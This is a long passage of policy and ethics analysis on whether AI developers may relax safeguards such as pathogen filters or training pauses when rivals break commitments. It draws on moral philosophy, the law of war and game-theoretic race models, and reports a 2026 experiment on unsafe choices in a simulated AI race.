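Suppose one of the two developers proposes that both keep their pathogen filters, and the other agrees but then quietly removes its own. The first developer's filter may still stop a few amateurs, so the developer can't say that keeping it makes no difference. It can complain that the situation is unfair, because it promised on the understanding that both would share the burden and now bears it alone. Most people would say that the cheat has lost any right to the other's restraint. Some go further and treat moral rules in general as a bargain that binds each side only while the others keep it.

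### Hobbes on keeping rules that others break

Thomas Hobbes gives the classic version of this idea in *Leviathan* (1651). He imagines people living without government and works out the rules that reason would recommend to them, such as seeking peace and keeping agreements. These rules always bind a person's conscience (*in foro interno*), so he must want everyone to follow them, but they bind his actions (*in foro externo*) only where he can follow them safely. Someone who kept all his promises where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others", and Hobbes thinks nobody has a duty to do that.

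Hobbes says kings are always in this position towards one another because no power rules over them. His argument therefore fits the United States and China better than two American companies, which can sue each other. But even between states, the release from duty he offers is narrower than it seems.

A fear of being cheated cancels an agreement only if it rests on something that happened after the agreement was made. Hobbes reasons that a suspicion that didn't stop someone from making a promise can't excuse him from keeping it. He also rejects an exception for people known to break their word, since anyone who thought them too dishonest to deal with shouldn't have made the agreement. An American president who signed a treaty despite Beijing's record couldn't later cite that record as a reason to ignore the treaty, but could cite a newly discovered secret training run.

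Anthropic would struggle to pass this test. It had foreseen reckless rivals when it first promised to pause, and by its own account it dropped the promise before the situation it feared had arisen. Its other reasons for the change had nothing to do with rivals breaking their commitments. The comparison is loose because Anthropic made its promise to the public, not to its competitors.

Hobbes also says that nobody is a fit judge in his own case. People without a government have to judge for themselves anyway, which is one of his reasons for wanting a government. A developer that decides whether its rival's safeguards are weak enough to justify relaxing its own has the same conflict of interest.

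The duty still binds in conscience when a developer is excused from acting on it. Hobbes describes this duty as an "unfeigned and constant endeavour", so a developer that relaxes its safeguards out of fear must keep working for conditions in which it could restore them. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy came close to requiring this, because the company promised to press for regulation if it ever used the policy's exception. A company that cites careless rivals while lobbying against a law that would bind them fails Hobbes's test, even if the rivals are as careless as it says.

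### Duties to a rival and duties to everyone

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, calls the study of how to act when others don't do their part "partial compliance theory". He considers its problems the urgent ones, though most of the book is about a society where people comply. He also separates two kinds of moral requirement that Hobbes's argument does not distinguish. People take on obligations through voluntary acts, such as making a promise or accepting the benefits of a shared arrangement, and normally owe them to particular people. They have natural duties, such as the duty not to injure anyone, whether or not they have agreed to them, and owe these to people generally.

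The rival's breach plausibly cancels the developer's obligation to that rival to keep its filter. But the developer also has a natural duty not to endanger the people whom an attacker could kill with its model. Those people didn't break any agreement, so the rival's breach doesn't release the developer from its duty to them. This is the main difficulty with treating safeguards as a bargain between competitors.

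Rawls says that we have a duty to help people in danger if we can do so without excessive risk or loss to ourselves. He attaches no such condition when he lists the duty not to injure. A developer that finds its safeguards expensive would therefore prefer to describe them as help to the public, but that description is hard to accept when the danger comes from the developer's own model.

Rawls makes a similar point about intolerant religious sects. A sect that would suppress others if it could has no right to complain when they suppress it. But that doesn't entitle them to suppress it, because other people may object on behalf of justice itself. Others' readiness to act unjustly releases us from our duty to uphold just institutions only if our own legitimate interests are at considerable risk. Even then, Rawls allows restrictions only on the intolerant sect. The equivalent in AI would be a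 measure aimed at the careless developer, such as keeping its models off the market. Dropping one's own filter in response would mostly endanger people other than that developer.

### Doing one's share when others don't

If safeguards were a kind of help, fairness would matter more. Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that people share the task of helping others, and that morality shouldn't demand more from those who do their part when others don't do theirs. His "compliance condition", as *Give Till It Hurts?* explains, caps what each person must do at what would be required if everyone complied.

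Suppose five equally large AI companies each ought to pay 2% of their revenue into a fund for detecting engineered outbreaks, and three refuse. The other two would have to pay 5% each to make up the difference, but on Murphy's view they are obliged to pay only 2%.

Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, thinks this limit is too rigid. He imagines Jane and John coming across two drowning children, each of whom either adult could easily save. John refuses. Murphy accepts that Jane has no duty to save the second child, which most people find very hard to believe. Murphy denies that asking people to make up for others is unfair in the standard sense, because everyone faces the same demand. Horton thinks it is unfair, but he treats the unfairness as one consideration among others, weak if Jane only gets wet and stronger the more she must sacrifice. On this view, if paying 5% would prevent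 a pandemic, the two willing companies should probably pay it and object loudly to the other three's conduct.

Murphy and Horton disagree about whether one must do more than one's share, but neither suggests that a person may do less than their share because others have done nothing. John's refusal doesn't permit Jane to abandon both children. A competitor clause does permit a developer to do less, so it goes well beyond the complaint that careful people end up doing the careless people's share.

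Murphy also limits his argument to duties to help others. He thinks a rule against killing applies to each person separately, and that with such rules "we are not in it together, but each on our own". Fair shares might therefore limit how much safety research a company has to do for the rest of the industry, but they have much less bearing on whether it must stop its own agents from attacking a hospital.

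### Kavka on defensive wrongdoing

Among philosophers, Gregory Kavka comes closest to addressing the position of a company with unscrupulous competitors, in *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right* (1983). He imagines two men in a stalled lift who distrust each other, each pointing a gun at the other. Pointing a loaded gun at someone is normally wrong, but here each man can reasonably do so in self-defence. Kavka calls a violation defensive if it is meant to avoid losing out to people who break the rules, and offensive if it is meant to gain an advantage over people who keep them.

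One of Kavka's business examples comes from Italy, where companies routinely reported 30 to 70% less profit than they had made and tax officials treated the reported figure as a starting point for negotiation. An American bank's subsidiary reported its true profits and ended up paying more than its fair share. Kavka admires the manager's honesty but doesn't think morality required it.

He then limits the permission in four ways. A frontier developer would have trouble with most of them:

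- **No effective authority punishes the violation.** This is partly true of AI. California can fine a company for ignoring its own safety framework, but no American law sets a maximum level of risk. Kavka says that what matters is the conduct the law actually prevents.
- **The company is vulnerable to its rivals.** Google and Meta have enormous businesses outside frontier AI. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on it much more, but Anthropic's share price rose on the day it announced a six-week training delay.
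- **The company's collapse would badly damage the lives of its owners or employees.** Kavka thinks a business has no important right to survive apart from theirs. Ruin could be serious for some shareholders and staff, but experienced AI researchers can usually find another job.
- **The interests at stake outweigh the harm to bystanders and to competitors who still comply, and the unfairness to those competitors.** A developer's revenue would rarely outweigh a serious chance of a pandemic.

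The last condition explains why the Italian case seems much easier than the AI case. Underreporting profits mostly offset an unfair tax bill. Kavka shows what changes when others are at risk by filling the lift with children who could die in a shoot-out. It then becomes highly debatable whether either man may keep his gun raised, even though each is still as dangerous to the other as before.

Competitors who keep the rules also have a complaint. If three of five developers keep their filters and the fourth drops its own because the fifth did, the fourth gains an unfair advantage over the three. It is then free-riding on them, even if it only meant to protect itself from the fifth. Kavka adds that prominent companies have a special responsibility to comply because others are more likely to copy them. This makes it harder for Anthropic to justify dropping a safeguard because a rival did, since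 it stays at the frontier partly so that other companies will copy it.

### Whether competition has its own rules

*Ethics for Adversaries* (Applbaum, 2000) concludes that roles ordinarily "cannot mint moral permissions" to do what would otherwise be wrong. This counts against a chief executive who argues that her job lets her take risks for her shareholders that she couldn't take for herself, just as a boxer may hit people and a defence lawyer may try to free a client she thinks is guilty. Promising shareholders to win doesn't help, because a promise to wrong somebody else has no moral force.

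Applbaum pairs each of the usual defences with a stronger version and thinks people confuse the two. A campaign strategist who smears an opponent may say that someone else would do it if he didn't, which may be true but doesn't justify much. He may instead say that someone else would do it more viciously, which would justify a good deal if it were true. The argument that careful AI developers must keep up with careless ones is of the stronger kind, so it needs evidence that whoever took the careful developers' place would be worse.

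Applbaum similarly requires people who defend competition by its results to specify how each side's partisan behaviour leads to a good outcome for everybody. In a trial, a judge hears both lawyers before deciding, but two companies racing to train a dangerous model have no such judge. The worse model can also cause harm even if its developer loses the race.

### Conditional promises in the law of war

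Governments have made both conditional and unconditional promises about weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. Many states, including France, Britain and the Soviet Union, joined on condition that the ban would stop binding them towards any enemy that broke it. The Protocol didn't forbid states to make or store the weapons, so for these countries it amounted to a promise not to use them first.

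A competitor clause works much like a right to retaliate against a gas attack, except that its effects aren't limited to the violator. A German gas attack wouldn't have entitled Britain to use gas against Sweden, but when a developer drops its pathogen filter because of one rival, everyone loses the protection.

The conditional promise had some success. Germany and Britain both held large stocks of gas in the Second World War and didn't use it against each other on the battlefield, probably in part because each feared retaliation. But Italy had used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936 against people who couldn't retaliate in kind, and Italian officials defended it as a response to Ethiopian atrocities. A ban that rests on the threat of retaliation does little to protect people who can't retaliate, such as the schoolteacher in Kenya.

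Later treaties removed the condition. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 commits its members never "in any circumstances" to develop or keep such weapons, a step the United States had taken alone in 1969. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has similar wording and doesn't allow reservations to its articles. One reason for the change is that a state must keep a stockpile to be able to retaliate in kind, which gives its neighbours a reason to keep one too. Another is that a mistaken accusation could end the ban. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins, known as "yellow rain", in South-East Asia, but several scientists later argued that the yellow substance was bee droppings.

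An unconditional promise need not last forever. A state can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention if it gives 90 days' notice and explains which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The notice gives other states time to argue or prepare. AI developers could adopt the same rule for their safety frameworks, so that a company would have to announce and explain any decision to abandon a safeguard 90 days ahead.

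General treaty law also distinguishes between a bargain and a protection. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, a serious breach by one side can entitle the other to suspend or end a treaty, except for the parts of humanitarian treaties that protect people. An agreement between the United States and China to limit the size of training runs would be mostly a bargain, since each side accepts the limit in exchange for the other doing the same. If China broke it, the United States could reasonably resume larger runs. A requirement to test dangerous agents in sealed environments protects outsiders, so a Chinese breach would be a much weaker reason to drop it.

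### Where reprisals are still allowed

A reprisal is an act that would normally break the laws of war, which a state commits to make its enemy stop breaking them. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 forbid reprisals against prisoners, the wounded, and civilians in enemy hands. A 1977 protocol extends the ban to civilians generally and adds that one side's violations don't release the other from its duties to them.

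A state may still direct reprisals at enemy forces in the field, unless another treaty rules out the weapon or method. The United States never ratified the 1977 protocol. Britain did, but reserved the right to answer deliberate attacks on its civilians with measures that the protocol would otherwise forbid. It would first have to give a formal warning, and the decision would have to come from the highest level of government.

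Lawful reprisals also have to meet several general conditions, which make a useful comparison with OpenAI's competitor clause.

| Condition for a reprisal | OpenAI's clause |
|---|---|
| The enemy has seriously broken the law | A rival has developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, which may not break any law |
| The aim is to make the enemy comply | No such aim |
| Other means, such as a warning, have failed | No need to warn the rival or try anything else |
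| The response is proportionate | Safeguards must stay above the rival's, and overall risk must not rise meaningfully |
| It stops when the enemy complies | No stated duty to restore the safeguards |

OpenAI justifies its clause by overall risk and doesn't claim to be punishing anyone, so it doesn't have to meet these conditions. But the comparison shows that the clause has little to do with enforcing a shared rule, since a careless company loses nothing when OpenAI weakens its own safeguards, and might even welcome it. Hobbes allows revenge only for some future good, such as correcting the offender, so he would have seen no point in the clause as a punishment.

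### Supreme emergency

The political philosopher Michael Walzer defends an exception for the most extreme cases in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thinks a political community may deliberately attack innocent people if it faces an imminent and extraordinary danger and has no other way to avert it. His example is Britain in 1940 and 1941, when it stood almost alone against Nazi Germany and could strike back at the German homeland only with bombers. Rawls (1995), in *50 Years After Hiroshima*, accepts the exception for Britain but says it had ended by the Battle of Stalingrad at the latest and never applied to the United States in its war with Japan.

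A government that feared an adversary's lead in AI would have to show that the lead was a danger of this kind, not just that it would be very harmful. Rawls notes that a democracy might do better to accept defeat on moderate terms, but that Hitler accepted no political relationship with his enemies. The United States and China do have a political relationship, since they have a trade truce and have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. An adversary's lead might still qualify if it would let one government dominate the others permanently, as Amodei fears, but a few months' advantage in hacking wouldn't be enough.

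The danger also has to be imminent, which is hard to argue while the United States is, by ChinaTalk's estimate, months ahead. Supporters of looser rules can reply that a country whose AI was improving itself might gain a decisive lead within weeks, so waiting for clear evidence would mean acting too late. That worry is reasonable, but it would justify emergency measures at any time, because any distant danger can be described as one that might arrive suddenly. A government could partly address it by deciding now what evidence would count as an emergency and which safeguards it would then relax.

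Before a government could claim that it had no other means, it would have to try those that don't endanger bystanders, such as protecting model weights from theft and tightening chip controls. Relaxing safeguards would also have to work. An official study in August 1941 found that only about a third of the British bomber crews who thought they had attacked their targets had come within five miles of them. Bombing, the country's last resort, was much less effective than its leaders had believed. A country that weakened its test environments might similarly gain a few weeks, then lose them to a security incident.

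Walzer thinks that leaders who use the exception remain guilty of a wrong against the people they kill, even though they had to do it. He sees some recognition of this guilt in Britain's reluctance to honour Arthur Harris, who led its bomber force, as it honoured other commanders. By the same reasoning, a leader who relaxed AI safeguards in an emergency should admit whom he had put at risk, accept liability if they were harmed, and restore the safeguards as soon as he could. An executive who says a rival left her no choice is denying the guilt that Walzer thinks she should accept.

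Companies can't use Walzer's supreme emergency doctrine on their own behalf. He bases it on the survival of political communities, and he doesn't let individuals kill innocent people to save themselves. A developer facing bankruptcy has a weaker claim than a community facing destruction or a person facing death.

### Objections to the emergency exception

Medina, in *The Incompatibility of Rawls's Justice as Fairness and His Just War Approach*, objects that the exception treats innocent people merely as means, which Rawls's own theory of justice forbids. The philosopher Tony Coady has questioned why states should have this privilege when other groups in desperate danger don't. Consequentialists can instead object that if saving enough lives can justify killing innocent people, it seems arbitrary to count those lives only when a whole community is at stake.

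Most of the German civilians killed by Allied bombs died after the emergency had passed. Rawls says that the bombing of Hiroshima grew out of what had happened before, and that weighing costs and benefits in wartime "justifies too much, too easily". Emergency rules for AI could also outlast the emergency, especially if companies had built their products and schedules around weaker safeguards.

But the comparison with bombing is too harsh on developers in one respect, because British crews meant to hit cities full of civilians, whereas a developer that relaxes its safeguards doesn't want anyone to die. The rules on unintended harm are a closer match. Under the 1977 protocol, an attack on a military target may kill civilians if their expected deaths aren't excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. That standard is less demanding than supreme emergency, and a government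 could sometimes meet it. But the government would have to specify the advantage, and "staying ahead of China" is neither concrete nor direct.

### Whether bystanders are safer if the careful side wins

People who want to relax safeguards can accept all this and still argue that the schoolteacher in Kenya should support them. She has broken no rule and hasn't agreed to any risk. But she will have to live with the winner's model, and she may be safer if the winner is careful. If so, relaxing a safeguard to help the careful side win would serve her interests as well as the developer's.

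Suppose someone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe is 2% if the careful side wins with its safeguards in place and 10% if the careless side wins. Each side is equally likely to win, so her overall risk is 6%. If the careful side drops some safeguards, her risk when it wins rises to 4%. This makes her safer only if it also raises the careful side's chance of winning from 50% to more than 67%. If dropping the safeguards raised her risk to 6%, she would be no safer even if the careful side were certain to win.

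A developer that relied on this reply would therefore need to estimate how much its chance of winning would improve after the rival had reacted. It would need to know how much danger it was adding, preferably from independent tests of its model. It would also need good evidence that the rival was more dangerous to outsiders, not just that it was a competitor or a foreign adversary. For example, a Chinese victory might be much worse than an American one for people in Washington but make little difference to people in Nairobi.

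For its victory to be worth having, the developer would have to remain more careful than its rival. If it wins by copying the rival's methods, it may have lost that difference. A binding promise to use its lead to improve safety would help, and Anthropic's policy already includes a version that applies when the company has a clear lead. Without such a promise, others have to trust that a company that relaxed its safeguards to get ahead will restore them once it leads.

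None of this gives the betrayed developer much reason to remove its pathogen filter. The filter is such a small burden that removing it would put people in more danger without making a careful developer noticeably more likely to win. The developer can still publish what its rival did, ask for compensation if their agreement allowed it, and stop keeping any promise that benefited only the rival.

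## Whether lowering safeguards in a race lowers total risk

A pathogen filter slows a developer too little to decide a race, but some safeguards slow it substantially. If a careful developer stopped delaying its training runs and used its monitoring chips for research instead, it might win more often. Total risk would fall only if winning more often reduced risk by more than the weaker safeguards increased the danger from its own model. The rival might also speed up in response.

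### A break-even condition

Suppose two sides are racing and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The careful side wins with probability *p*. Its system carries risk *a*, and the rival's carries a higher risk *b*. Total risk is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which equals *b* − *p*(*b* − *a*). This is the rival's risk minus the product of the careful side's safety advantage and its chance of winning.

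If the careful side lowers its safeguards, its own risk rises to *c* and its chance of winning rises to *q*. Total risk becomes *b* − *q*(*b* − *c*), which is lower than before only if *q*(*b* − *c*) is greater than *p*(*b* − *a*).

An invented example shows how much a careful developer's chance of winning must rise before relaxing its safeguards lowers total risk. The rival would create a 20% risk if it won, and the careful developer would create a 5% risk. The careful developer has a 40% chance of winning, so total risk is 14%. If it relaxes its safeguards until its own risk is 10%, its safety advantage shrinks from 15 percentage points to 10. Its chance of winning must then exceed 60% for total risk to fall.

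The rival may also respond by dropping some of its own safeguards if it sees itself losing ground. Its risk might then rise to 25%, and the careful side's chance of winning might fall back to 40%.

| | Careful side's chance of winning | Careful side's risk | Rival's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody relaxes | 40% | 5% | 20% | 14% |
| Careful side relaxes, rival doesn't respond | 70% | 10% | 20% | 13% |
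| Careful side relaxes, rival responds | 40% | 10% | 25% | 19% |

Even raising the chance of winning from 40% to 70% lowers total risk by only one point, while a response from the rival raises it by five. With these figures, relaxing safeguards increases expected total risk if the chance that the rival responds is greater than one in six.

### If the loser's system is dangerous too

The condition assumes that the loser's system does no harm. That might be true if the first superintelligence could stop anyone else from building one. So far, being first to market hasn't stopped rivals. OpenAI released the first popular chatbot in 2022, and its rivals kept training and caught up.

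Loss-of-control risks mostly add up across developers, so a rival that comes second can still cause a disaster. If both systems exist and fail independently, total risk in the illustration is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 24%, regardless of who wins. It rises to 28% if the careful developer relaxes its safeguards and its own risk goes from 5% to 10%.

Relaxing safeguards could still lower total risk if the careful side won and then made its rival safer. The rival's risk would have to fall from 20% to below about 15.6% to offset the careful side's added risk. Someone who defends relaxing therefore needs to explain how being ahead would let the careful side make its rival safer, such as by buying it, setting an example it would follow, or persuading a government to regulate it.

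### Racing to the Precipice

The illustration takes the rival's response as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) works out how teams would respond to one another if each did the best it could for itself, and several later models build on it.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's system matters, and its chance of causing a disaster is 1 minus its safety. A team can overtake almost any rival by lowering its safety when µ is small, but capability mostly decides the race when µ is large.

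Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a little safety gains a little more chance of winning, in proportion to 1/µ. The value of that gain is the added chance multiplied by the team's safety level and the enmity. But the team also slightly raises the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are 1 in *n* if there are *n* teams. These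 effects balance when safety equals µ divided by the product of the enmity and *n*.

With two teams, full enmity and a µ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Because both teams have cut safety equally, each still wins half the time. If both had taken every precaution, each would have had the same chance of winning, with no risk of disaster.

More teams make this worse because each team expects to win less often, so its own recklessness harms it less often. The table applies the paper's formulas to a race in which µ is 2.

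| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because some teams learn that they have a reason to gamble. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk if it is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from a runner-up close behind the leader. The leader has to cut its own safety until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. The leader's safety level then equals the capability gap between them divided by the enmity. With full enmity, a leader who is 0.3 ahead has a safety level of only 0.3, and its system has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. A leader who is 1 or more ahead can take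 every precaution.

There are exceptions. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, extra teams can lower the risk, because the weak teams, which take the risks, are less likely to win a crowded race. If enmity and µ are both low, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

These percentages come from a model in which teams choose their level of safety once, can't make agreements, and trade safety for speed at a fixed rate, so they aren't forecasts. The finding about knowledge is also a poor argument against inspections, because inspections would reveal rivals' safeguards as well as their capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach an agreement.

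The model supports the idea that a large lead lets a developer be careful, but the lead has to come from capability. A developer that gets ahead by dropping its safeguards has given up the caution that the lead was supposed to allow.

### Adding luck to the race

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. A number they call decisiveness sets how reliably the higher score wins. At zero, each state is equally likely to win, whatever its score. As decisiveness rises without limit, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win, as in the 2013 model.

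More decisive races, where luck matters less, are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. In one simulation, making capabilities public raises the risk only if decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, the benefit of showing some states that they are too far apart to race outweighs the danger of showing others that they are close.

Their formula gives a rough estimate of how much a developer might gain by relaxing its safeguards. In the earlier illustration, the careful side gave up five points of safety. At a decisiveness of 6, that would raise the careful side's chance of winning from 40% to about 47% if the rival did not respond. Decisiveness would have to be about 16 to reach the break-even point of 60%. But a more decisive race also gives the rival a stronger reason to respond, because it too would gain more by relaxing.

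Nobody can measure decisiveness directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states think it is high when they can predict technical progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and it was spending heavily to build one first. If AI developers can predict how much capability they will get from more computing power, their race may be fairly decisive too.

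The space race is their example of a close and public contest. President Eisenhower made speed a priority for the American satellite programme only after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. An American launch failed that December, and another succeeded early the next year. The case fits the prediction that a visible rival makes a country hurry. It is weaker evidence about shared danger, since a failed satellite launch doesn't threaten the other side.

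Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's. Both states then invest less in safety. When a state wins, its own precautions provide only part of the protection. When it loses, they help make the rival's victory a success, but a state with full enmity gives that benefit no weight. When neither state knows its capability, full enmity and equal weight for both states' safety halve each state's investment, unless the race was already safe enough for full precautions. So if every system adds risk, relaxing safeguards does more direct harm, and rivals also have less reason to be careful in the first place.

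### Time, budgets and laggards

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds in which unsafe developers work faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their winnings. Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, and the final prize is much larger than anything earned along the way. Two unsafe developers finish in two-thirds of the time, but they keep the prize only if they avoid a setback. Both would be better off working safely if the chance of a setback is above a third (1 − 1/1.5).

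Developers may not work safely, because an unsafe developer that races a safe one takes the whole prize, and others imitate it. Unsafe work stops spreading only when the chance of a setback is above about 78%. When the chance is between 33% and 78%, unsafe work spreads and leaves all developers worse off.

Han and colleagues think that when the risk of a setback is below 33%, regulation could do harm by slowing down useful work. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that setbacks fall on the developers, individually or collectively, and they measure welfare as the developers' average payoff, which excludes everyone else. A developer might reasonably accept a one-third chance of losing its own money, but a regulator can't infer from that how much risk the developer may impose on other people.

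With a 60% chance of a setback, unsafe developers take over when the race is short. In a long race, income along the way matters more, and developers do better if they work safely, or if they start safely and then copy their rival's last move.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides a fixed budget between speed and safety. When more companies share the industry's resources, they put a larger part of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. With enough competitors, companies in the model keep racing even though each expects AGI to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them even if they dropped out, while staying in gives them a chance to win.

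In this model, if one company can credibly commit to being slower and safer, its competitors should slow down as well, according to an account by the authors' school, UChicago Harris (2026). The same reasoning suggests that a company that visibly speeds up will make its competitors hurry. It also gives a careful company an alternative to relaxing its safeguards, at least if others believe its promises.

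More money for AI companies speeds up AGI in every version of the model, but it can also lower the risk when there are few companies, because they spend some of the money on safety. A government that wants a careful company to keep up might therefore do better to give it chips than to let it skip tests.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states can wait to use a technology until they understand it better. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, waits unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is fairly capable may use the technology before it is safe, because that is its best chance of winning. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

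That is close to the opposite of the 2013 result, in which a large gap between the two best teams made the race safer. A careful developer that relaxes its safeguards to pull ahead could calm a weak rival, or it could push a strong and hostile one into a gamble. The developer would need to know which kind of rival it had before relying on either effect.

### When mutual restraint is stable

These models mostly describe races in which each side wants to cut corners. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, asks when companies would prefer not to cut corners. It assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but admits that this may be wrong, since companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes.

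A company in their analysis compares two averages, weighted by how likely it thinks its rival is to be careful. One is what it can expect if it is careful itself, and the other is what it can expect if it isn't. Five things make it more likely to choose care:

- It trusts its rival to be careful too.
- Both gain a lot if both are careful.
- It loses little if it is careful and the rival isn't.
- It gains little by cutting corners while the rival is careful.
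- Both lose a lot if neither is careful.

Laws and customers can change most of these. Drug companies also gain by getting to market early, but fines, lawsuits and lost sales make selling a dangerous drug expensive. Askell and colleagues think this is the most plausible reason those companies don't race to the bottom.

Both trust and distrust between companies can be self-reinforcing. If one company becomes visibly less willing to rely on another, the other has a reason to do the same. Relaxing a safeguard can therefore do harm beyond the immediate danger it adds, because it makes the next agreement harder to reach. Companies can also start this cycle by accident, since they may disagree about what counts as being careful, and one may fall short without meaning to.

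Mutual restraint can last in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, but not in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. The trust dilemma is also called a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, works out when a race to superintelligence becomes a Stag Hunt. If one side has paused and the other builds anyway, the builder either wins or loses control of its system. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, building is worthwhile only when the chance of losing control is below 10%. Above that, the second side would rather keep the pause.

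If a country is confident that its rival is keeping a pause, the harm from losing the race doesn't affect its decision, because a paused rival can't win. Fear of an adversary's victory explains why a country would race against a rival it expects to race, but not why it would break the pause.

Whether a government would keep a pause also depends on how large it believes the risk is. With the same nine-to-one ratio, a government that puts the risk at 20% would keep the pause, while one that puts it at 2% would break it. The cautious government then has good reason not to trust the other, even though it would prefer restraint itself. Persuading a sceptical rival that the danger is real may therefore help an agreement more than promising to comply with it.

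The post assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. In a comment, its author explains that if a loser's system can cause one too, and that risk is high enough, holding back becomes the better choice even against a rival that builds, because a second dangerous system would add to the danger. The assumption that made relaxing safeguards look useful in the break-even condition also helps make racing look unavoidable.

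Restraint can also benefit both rivals. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer if each country gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. When the rewards of being ahead are high, whether such a pact can work depends on how far ahead the leader is.

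### The 2026 race experiment

All of this is theory about what self-interested players would do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of it on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online through Prolific, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Their average age was 28.5, and 44% came from South Africa.

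Each participant played a company racing against one anonymous competitor. In each round, both simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Players could see each other's last move, earnings, risk and progress.

If both players were safe, each earned 1 unit per round, and if both were unsafe, each earned 2. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Whoever had moved furthest at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared it.

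Only players who won or tied could then suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had played unsafe. Someone in the 60% group who played unsafe in half the rounds therefore had a 30% chance of a setback.

From the second round on, players played unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They also found no sign that people who liked to gamble played unsafe more often.

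The opponent's last move mattered more. For a player who had just played safe, seeing the opponent play unsafe multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.9, or about 2.4 in a simpler analysis. A player otherwise equally likely to choose either would then play unsafe 65 to 70% of the time.

Part of this may be because some pairs were more reckless from the start. When the researchers allowed for such differences in another analysis, the odds rose by a factor of only about 1.3, which would take the same player from 50% to 57%. That result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

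The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one analysis, when both players had just played safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but the effect was barely significant. It wasn't significant in an otherwise identical analysis that left out players' first moves. The pattern reversed among players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, and those further ahead were somewhat more likely to play unsafe again.

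Over a race of average length, two players who were always safe could expect 59 units each. Two who were always unsafe could expect about 61 each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Unsafe play in the 10% group therefore wasn't a failure to cooperate, because it was slightly better for both players. In the other two groups, people often made choices that left both players worse off.

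The percentages are not estimates for companies or governments. The participants were playing for a few pounds, whereas OpenAI has engineers, lawyers and a board who can argue for months about a single decision, and it can lose customers or face a lawsuit if it gets one wrong. Each race had only two players, no regulator, and no members of the public whom a setback could harm. The loser was also safe, but people in a country that loses an AI race could still die from the winner's mistake.

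Every participant faced a competitor, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. The findings about the opponent's moves and race position came from analyses that the researchers chose after their original predictions failed. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these findings are associations and don't prove that one move caused the next.

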